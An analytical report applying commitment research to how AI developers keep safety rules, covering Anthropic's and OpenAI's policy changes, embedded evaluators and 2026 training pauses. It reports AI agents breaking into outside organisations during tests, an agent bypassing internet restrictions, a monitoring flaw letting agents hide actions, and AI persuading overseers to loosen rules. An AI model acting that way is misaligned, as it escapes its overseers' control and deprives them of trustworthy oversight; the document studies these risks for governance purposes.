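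Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank until it better understood what such models could do. Its promise to pause was therefore least specific for the models where a pause would matter most.

Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and by May 2026 it had issued eight versions. Its record of the changes (2026) lists some small breaches from the first year. One round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied the level 3 safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

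Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they would help a real attacker, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped, so it couldn't count on them to hold other companies to the same standard. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. A report by RAND, a research organisation, described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

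Anthropic has replaced the pledge with safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

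The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He added that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Other critics said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the old policy was binding.

Anthropic's own account partly supports these critics. In 2023 it had recognised that it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. So it dropped the pledge over a problem it had expected, much as a partly naive person foresees a temptation but underestimates it. But a pause by one company might do little good if less careful rivals carried on, and keeping a promise that no longer serves its purpose isn't obviously better than admitting that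 it doesn't. Anthropic also made the change openly, before it reached the higher levels.

Some of the later changes gave outsiders more power. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. These provisions don't let the Trust stop a model's training.

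### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

OpenAI has a similar policy called the Preparedness Framework. The Decoder reports that models with High capability need safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability also need them during development. An internal safety group assesses the safeguards, but management makes the final decision.

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that, under its framework, it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

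Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. The danger is that each company treats another's carelessness as a reason to lower its own standards. A clause written in advance is still better than an unplanned change, because outsiders know what to expect and the company has to announce the adjustment. But OpenAI judges for itself whether its conditions hold, whereas SEED savers who wanted their money early had to document an emergency to the bank.

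### How companies did on their 2023 promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores each company on what it had publicly done to meet them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group made up of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

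A company with a low score may have kept its commitments without telling anyone. Many of the commitments also didn't specify clearly what a company had to do. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies or required them to report what they did, so more than two years later outsiders still couldn't tell how far most had complied. The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior, since some would have taken the same steps anyway.

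### Letting outsiders in

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

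Neither pledge settled what evaluators could see or publish, or who would pay them. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and acknowledged that no standards existed. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

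In October Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, much broader access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

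OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Their terms differ a good deal from those METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
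| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can freely talk to |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

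(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.)

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

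Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes evaluators will make voluntary commitments more binding. Transluce has some protection against pressure because it takes no payment from OpenAI, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

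Evaluators can find problems even with limited access. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

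Staff who feel free to talk can also help evaluators find what a company has overlooked. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the firings may make other staff more cautious about speaking to evaluators.

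### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is a single page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and use;
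- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". It improves on the 2023 commitments by assigning someone to check compliance, but the companies choose their own auditors, and their own boards are the last layer of enforcement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer.

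Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their work with evaluators as part of how they meet the accord. OpenAI can plausibly claim this even though it has fallen short of Altman's pledge, because the accord asks for an independent evaluator but doesn't require employee-like access.

The companies had no published timetable until 3 December, when they met administration officials. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. It is too early to judge follow-through, but the dates will make a delay easier to notice.

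The law can also penalise harmful conduct that breaks no enforceable promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Developers have also held back when no rule clearly forced them to. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's account of the period, describes both decisions. The company apparently made them in response to the attack rather than because a model had crossed a threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

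OpenAI took another step that month, which a rule came closer to requiring. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). The framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, but OpenAI didn't place Astra in that category until 1 September, so it did what the rule would have required before the rule clearly applied.

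*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills that month and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contained the old pledge, though under an April clarification the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic therefore seems to have made this decision at the time too.

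OpenAI paused again in September, when an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed American government websites. By September the framework required safeguards during Astra's development, but management still had to judge whether the existing ones were good enough.

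OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before a dangerous model is released, so it supported waiting, but the company's managers made the decision.

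These steps are good evidence that developers will sometimes accept delays for safety. But most of the steps followed an embarrassing incident or a worrying test, when continuing would also have carried an obvious risk to the company. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop at a threshold it had set years earlier if nothing had yet gone wrong and a rival was catching up.

### How users' approval habits change

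Individual users also oversee AI. Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs computer code, normally asks for permission before certain actions, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

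Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching for signs of trouble. This may be a sensible use of users' attention if most actions are harmless and they can undo mistakes. It works less well for actions that do immediate damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

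Some of the difference may arise because people who trust the tool less stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. These users also hadn't promised to check every action, so the figures measure how their habits differ with experience, not how often they break a commitment.

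## What the evidence predicts for people who oversee AI

The research on savers, smokers and gym members applies to overseers only if overseers abandon their rules for similar reasons. Sometimes they clearly do. A manager who has promised to test a model thoroughly faces delay and lost sales now, while the benefit comes later and may never be visible. But an overseer can also drop a rule because she now believes it is a mistake. The AI system she oversees may have convinced her, and its argument may be correct. Overseers also work in organisations that have rivals, whereas most people in the experiments decided alone.

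### Temptation and persuasion

Suppose a safety test costs 6 today and brings a benefit of 8 later. A tempted overseer with β = 0.6 knows the benefit is 8, but on the day it feels like 4.8, so she skips the test. Another overseer has no present bias, but an AI has persuaded her that the test's benefit is only 5, so she skips it too.

The two decisions look the same to an observer but call for different remedies. A day's notice is enough for the tempted overseer, who wants to run the test when she decides in advance. The persuaded overseer still values the test at 5 − 6 = −1, so a notice period doesn't help unless she uses it to check the AI's argument. A penalty of 1.2 for skipping the test would make either of them run it. But if the AI was right about the benefit, the penalty forces the persuaded overseer to run a test that isn't worth running.

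Persuasion is also harder to notice than breaking a resolution not to smoke, because an overseer who has been persuaded believes she has learned something. She therefore gets little of the experience that seems to have taught the Indian data-entry workers how much help they needed.

As far as outsiders know, no developer has yet dropped a safety rule because an AI argued against the rule. The pressures on developers so far have been rivals, delays and unclear test results. Research on commitment is fairly useful for predicting how developers will respond to delays, but much less useful for predicting what will happen when a very capable system argues against its own restrictions.

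### How well AI systems persuade people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

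| Persuader | Shift in agreement beyond the comparison group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 | 4.2 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but didn't clearly make them more persuasive.

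The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants were bad at telling whether those claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An overseer with the same weakness couldn't rely on her own sense of whether an argument was honest.

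In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence over the comparison group, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. So the AI's advantage extended beyond survey answers to giving money, though a pound is a very small stake.

The participants were paid survey-takers talking to strangers, and they had no duty to resist persuasion. An overseer can consult colleagues, read the system's records and run tests. She probably also knows more about the subject, which should help a little, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But she may talk to the system every day for months, and nobody has measured the effect of that. The researchers also told the AI what to argue for, so the experiments can't show whether a system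 would try to weaken its own oversight. A few people have bet money in informal games that they could refuse to release someone playing a confined AI, and some gave in, but the games were too few and too poorly documented to offer more than very weak evidence.

### When a group makes the decision

A group can be present-biased even if none of its members is. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who both discount the future exponentially. Constantine multiplies a benefit by 0.5 for each day of waiting, and Patience multiplies it by 0.8. They make joint decisions by adding up what each option is worth to them. Offered 10 units of pleasure each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare

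10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5

and take the 10 today. If both options are a day further away, they compare

10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35

and plan to wait. When the day comes they will change their minds, because the comparison will again be 20 with 19.5. The reversal happens because Constantine hardly cares about distant days, so Patience has more influence over plans for them.

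Jackson and Yariv prove a more general result. If a group's members discount the future at different rates, and the group always follows their wishes when they all agree, then its choices can be consistent over time only if they follow one member's preferences. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) reports an experiment in which people chose payments for others who differed in patience. Three-quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent.

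But each of those planners decided alone, and groups that talk may behave differently. In *Patience and time consistency in collective decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon, 2025), group members discussed how they meant to vote, and the groups were both patient and highly consistent, while individuals were neither. *Collective Intertemporal Decisions and Heterogeneity in Groups* (2021) also reports that groups of three were more patient than individuals. The effect came from groups in which at least one member stood to gain a lot from waiting. This suggests that who sits on a company's board may matter as much as what its safety policy requires, though laboratory groups have no investors or competitors to worry about.

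Millner and Heal point out in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that the theoretical result assumes a group weighs its members' wishes afresh each day. Constantine and Patience could instead keep the weights they started with. On the second day they would still compare 13 with 13.35, and would wait as planned. But Patience's wishes would count for more and more. After ten days they would have about 110 times the weight of Constantine's (1.6 to the power of 10), and he might well demand a new arrangement. A company that tried to keep its founders' original priorities would face similar pressure from newer staff and investors.

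A group may also fail to agree on a commitment in the first place. *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2016) describes a legislature split into three equal groups, A, B and C. A moderate reform is worth 1 to A and −2 to C, and a radical one is worth −2 to A and 1 to C. B likes both reforms but prefers the radical one. Passing the moderate reform creates a 50 percent chance that the radical one becomes possible, in which case B and C will vote for it. A and C therefore each expect to lose 0.5 if the moderate reform passes, so together they block it.

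The legislature can't solve this by promising to stop at the moderate reform, because each proposal loses a vote to another. A and B prefer that promise to doing nothing, but B and C would rather promise to adopt the radical reform if they can, and A and C would rather do nothing than promise that. Roessler and colleagues show that this happens whenever a commitment could improve on the ordinary outcome and the same people have the same power at both stages. Even an unbreakable commitment can't solve the problem for a board in this position. Commitment can help if it changes who decides, for example by requiring an outsider's consent, or if members expect their own preferences to change, as with present bias.

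Competition can give a company a reason to drop a rule even when the company has no self-control problem. Suppose a company loses 6 by pausing and gains 8 if its rivals pause too, but only 5 if they don't. A company with no present bias (β = 1) should abandon the pause if it learns that its rivals will carry on, and a penalty for doing so would make it worse off. It needs an agreement that also binds its rivals. Much of what looks like weak will in AI companies may be a response to this problem, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

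### Five predictions

The research supports five predictions about overseers, mostly AI developers, up to the end of 2028. The percentages are rough judgements that allow for doubts about the original studies and for differences between overseers and the studies' participants.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers will adopt a safety rule with a fixed penalty, or let outsiders stop a training run | 85% | At least three of the six companies that signed the White House accord do so without a law requiring it |
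| Overseers who are surest that they can resist pressure will refuse to bind themselves or choose rules that are too weak | 55% | The most confident choose rules as strict as other people's and keep them as often |
| Developers will weaken most rules that they can amend alone once those rules delay them | 70% | At least half of such rules delay a major release by three months and survive unchanged |
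| Developers will weaken rules mostly when a release is close, or soon after hearing a case for the change | 60% | They weaken rules just as often at other times |
| Rules that outsiders set and enforce will hold more often than rules that developers set for themselves | 75% | Developers break the outside rules, or governments suspend them, at least as often |

#### Few will accept a costly commitment

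When researchers offered people contracts that put their own money at risk, about 22 percent accepted on average. Laibson's model of the one-hour chore suggests that demand for commitments should be even lower among AI developers, because demand falls as it becomes harder to predict what keeping a commitment would require people to give up. Nobody knows how long a pause in training would last or how far a company would fall behind its competitors.

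Developers' promises fit this prediction so far. None of the main promises carried a fixed penalty, and the outside evaluators given access by Anthropic and OpenAI can't stop a training run. But this doesn't show that developers are less willing to bind themselves than anyone else. If each of the six signatories had an independent 22 percent chance of accepting a costly commitment, there would be a 23 percent chance that none of them did (0.78^6).

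It also doesn't show that present bias is the reason. Even a perfectly patient company would find a burdensome commitment unattractive if it had rivals or a divided board. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also fits the prediction rather poorly. The company has given up a veto over METR's findings, which is a real loss of control over bad news, although it can still end the arrangement.

#### The most confident may bind themselves least

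John's model of commitment implies that people who expect to resist temptation will see no need for a penalty, or will choose one that is too small. By the same logic, overseers who think no argument could sway them will object to rules that assume one might. Their confidence may have little basis, since participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

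The evidence for this prediction is mixed even among ordinary people. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* reports that Mexican pawnshop borrowers who were certain of getting their gold back were no more likely than others to refuse instalments. In the workplace gym experiment, more confident employees were more likely to sign the pledge. In John's model, people who know themselves well may also refuse to commit, so we can't infer from a refusal alone that an overseer is overconfident.

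The record of developers can't settle the question either, because companies haven't published how likely they thought they were to keep their rules. Anthropic's promise to pause resembles partial naivety, but it could also have been a reasonable gamble on how governments would act. OpenAI may have included its exception for risky rivals because it expected to be tempted and wanted to promise only what it could keep, or, just as plausibly, because it wanted an easy way out.

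#### Developers will loosen the rules they control

A commitment is weak if there is any easy way out of it, and a company that wrote its own rule can usually get out by rewriting it. The risk of bad publicity discourages this, but probably less so when the company can give a respectable reason, which it nearly always can.

Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard just as that level's safeguards first applied, and later dropped its promise to pause.

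OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a counterexample to the prediction. When the framework became a real burden on the company in 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra and shelved the next version, without publicly invoking the framework's exception for risky rivals. Loosening the rules would have looked especially bad at the time, though, because OpenAI had just had an embarrassing security failure.

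Some of Anthropic's amendments also made its policy stricter, for instance by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in outside reviews. Similarly, Giné and colleagues found that in Malawi, almost half of the farmers who revised their choices moved money to the later date. The number of revisions is therefore a poor measure of weakness. A better measure is whether the revisions go mostly in one direction once a rule begins to burden the company.

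#### Timing may reveal the reason

In Malawi, people moved more money to the earlier payment date when they made the choice within six days of the first payment. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to that first payment is a model's release. As the release approaches, so do the revenue and prestige, while the harm that a safety rule might prevent stays distant and uncertain.

The effect of persuasion on an overseer should fade with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. An overseer who changes a rule the day after a persuasive conversation is probably acting when its effect is near its strongest. This is a reason to make her wait, but the follow-up doesn't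 show how long, because the effect could have faded within days or over months. A system that repeats its case every week might also keep the effect from fading.

The change to the level 3 standard fits the prediction well, since Anthropic made it just as the standard came into force. But Anthropic was also likely to discover any real faults in the standard then. The decision to drop the pause fits less well, because Anthropic made it before reaching the levels at which a pause was most likely. OpenAI's exception for risky rivals also fits less well, because OpenAI wrote it before announcing any need for it.

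Developers also tightened their controls at particular moments. The pauses of August and September 2026 came soon after security failures or worrying tests. If both loosening and tightening follow dramatic events, timing alone can't show whether developers gave in to temptation or learned something. For the prediction to hold, loosening must become more common than tightening as a release approaches, and there have been far too few changes to check that.

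#### Outside rules will hold better, if the outsiders hold

One argument for outside rules is that someone outside a company doesn't receive the revenue from a release and needn't spend her days talking to its AI. The pawnshop trial also gives them some support, since compulsory instalments reduced losses among borrowers who would have refused such a plan. But fewer than half of employees at the firms Choi and colleagues studied accepted their first automatic increase in saving, so a rule that others set but anyone can leave may not hold for long.

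Theory gives another reason to look at who makes the final decision. *Collective Self-Control* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2017) models voters with self-control problems who can pay to commit themselves. If the group decides when people consume but each person decides whether to commit, nobody commits, presumably because one person's commitment can't change what the group decides later. A safety team may be in the same position if it can set limits for itself but management decides on every release. An earlier version of the paper finds that, depending on how present bias varies among voters, people are best off, by their own initial judgement, when government makes both decisions or neither.

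Outsiders may also give in and help people escape their commitments. In *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015), politicians do this to win votes. Suppose every voter has 100 to spend over two periods and wants in advance to spend 50 in each. Voters know that when the first period arrives they will want to spend about 62, so they lock up 50 beforehand. A candidate can then win votes by borrowing 10 for each voter and repaying it from taxes in the second period, so that voters spend 60 and then 40.

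Voters who foresee this will lock up 60, receive the 10 and spend 50 in each period after all. But if the government can borrow 60 for each of them, they will spend 60 in the first period even if they lock up everything. Bisin and colleagues conclude that limits on government debt may be necessary, and that voters could be better off without locked savings. Australia and Chile had locked up people's pensions by law, and both allowed early withdrawals in 2020. A law that slows down AI could be weakened in a similar way, because the public may support it in advance and then demand the products it delays.

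The record of AI developers doesn't yet test this prediction, because none of the rules in it came from outsiders who could enforce them. The companies scored unevenly on their 2023 promises to the White House, which shows only that a government's involvement isn't enough. Meeting the accord's first deadline will also prove little, since hiring an auditor costs a company much less than delaying a model. The most costly restraint so far, the pauses in training at OpenAI, fits the prediction poorly because it came from the company's own managers.

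### When the argument for change is right

The most serious objection to binding overseers is that an argument for relaxing a safety rule can be right, whereas a smoker's craving gives him no new evidence about cigarettes. An overseer who has committed to ignoring such arguments may delay a useful medicine, keep running a test that doesn't work, or stick to a pause that only helps careless rivals. The objection is stronger for AI than for saving money, because a rule written in 2023 about the models of 2026 was sure to contain mistakes.

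How much the objection matters depends on how well the overseer can tell good arguments from bad ones. Let p be the share of proposals to relax a rule that are justified. Let a be her chance of accepting a justified proposal, and b her chance of accepting an unjustified one. On average, refusing every proposal does better than judging each one if

harm from a wrong change ÷ benefit from a right one > (a ÷ b) × (p ÷ (1 − p))

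Suppose nine in ten proposed changes are justified. An overseer who is equally likely to accept justified and unjustified changes should refuse them all only if an unjustified change does more than nine times as much harm as a justified one does good. If she accepts 90 percent of the justified changes and 10 percent of the others, the harm must be more than 81 times the good. Refusing every change therefore makes sense when a change could cause a catastrophe or the overseer has very poor judgement, but it makes little sense for most ordinary rules.

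Overseers don't have to choose between accepting arguments on the spot and ignoring them. They can bind themselves to a procedure for changing the rule. Suppose again that nine proposals in ten are justified, that a right change is worth 1, and that a wrong one costs 20. An overseer who accepts 90 percent of both kinds can expect

0.9 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = −0.99

for each proposal, which is worse than the zero she would get by refusing everything. Now suppose that a slow review accepts 80 percent of the justified proposals and 10 percent of the others, and that the delay uses up a fifth of the benefit. The result is

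0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.38

so the review does better than either. These numbers are invented, and the answer depends mainly on whether reviewers really can reject most of the bad proposals.

The persuasion experiments suggest some safeguards. Reviewers could require the AI to make its case in a short document, which would limit the number of claims, and check each claim before discussing whether the case convinces them. Someone who doesn't work with the system could approve the change. A company could also let anyone tighten a rule immediately but require notice and outside consent to loosen it. A false alarm would then cause some delay, but several people would have to agree before a rule was loosened by mistake.

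This reply only partly meets the objection. Limiting the AI to human speed and length reduced its persuasive effect to about 10 points, which still matched the best human debaters. A more capable system might find arguments that reviewers can't check at all, and then a would be close to b however long they took. An overseer may also not have time for a review, for example if a system correctly warns that it needs wider access immediately to stop an attack. If she has agreed in advance to refuse, she will sometimes refuse when she shouldn't, but if she makes an exception for emergencies, a system could invent one to get wider access.
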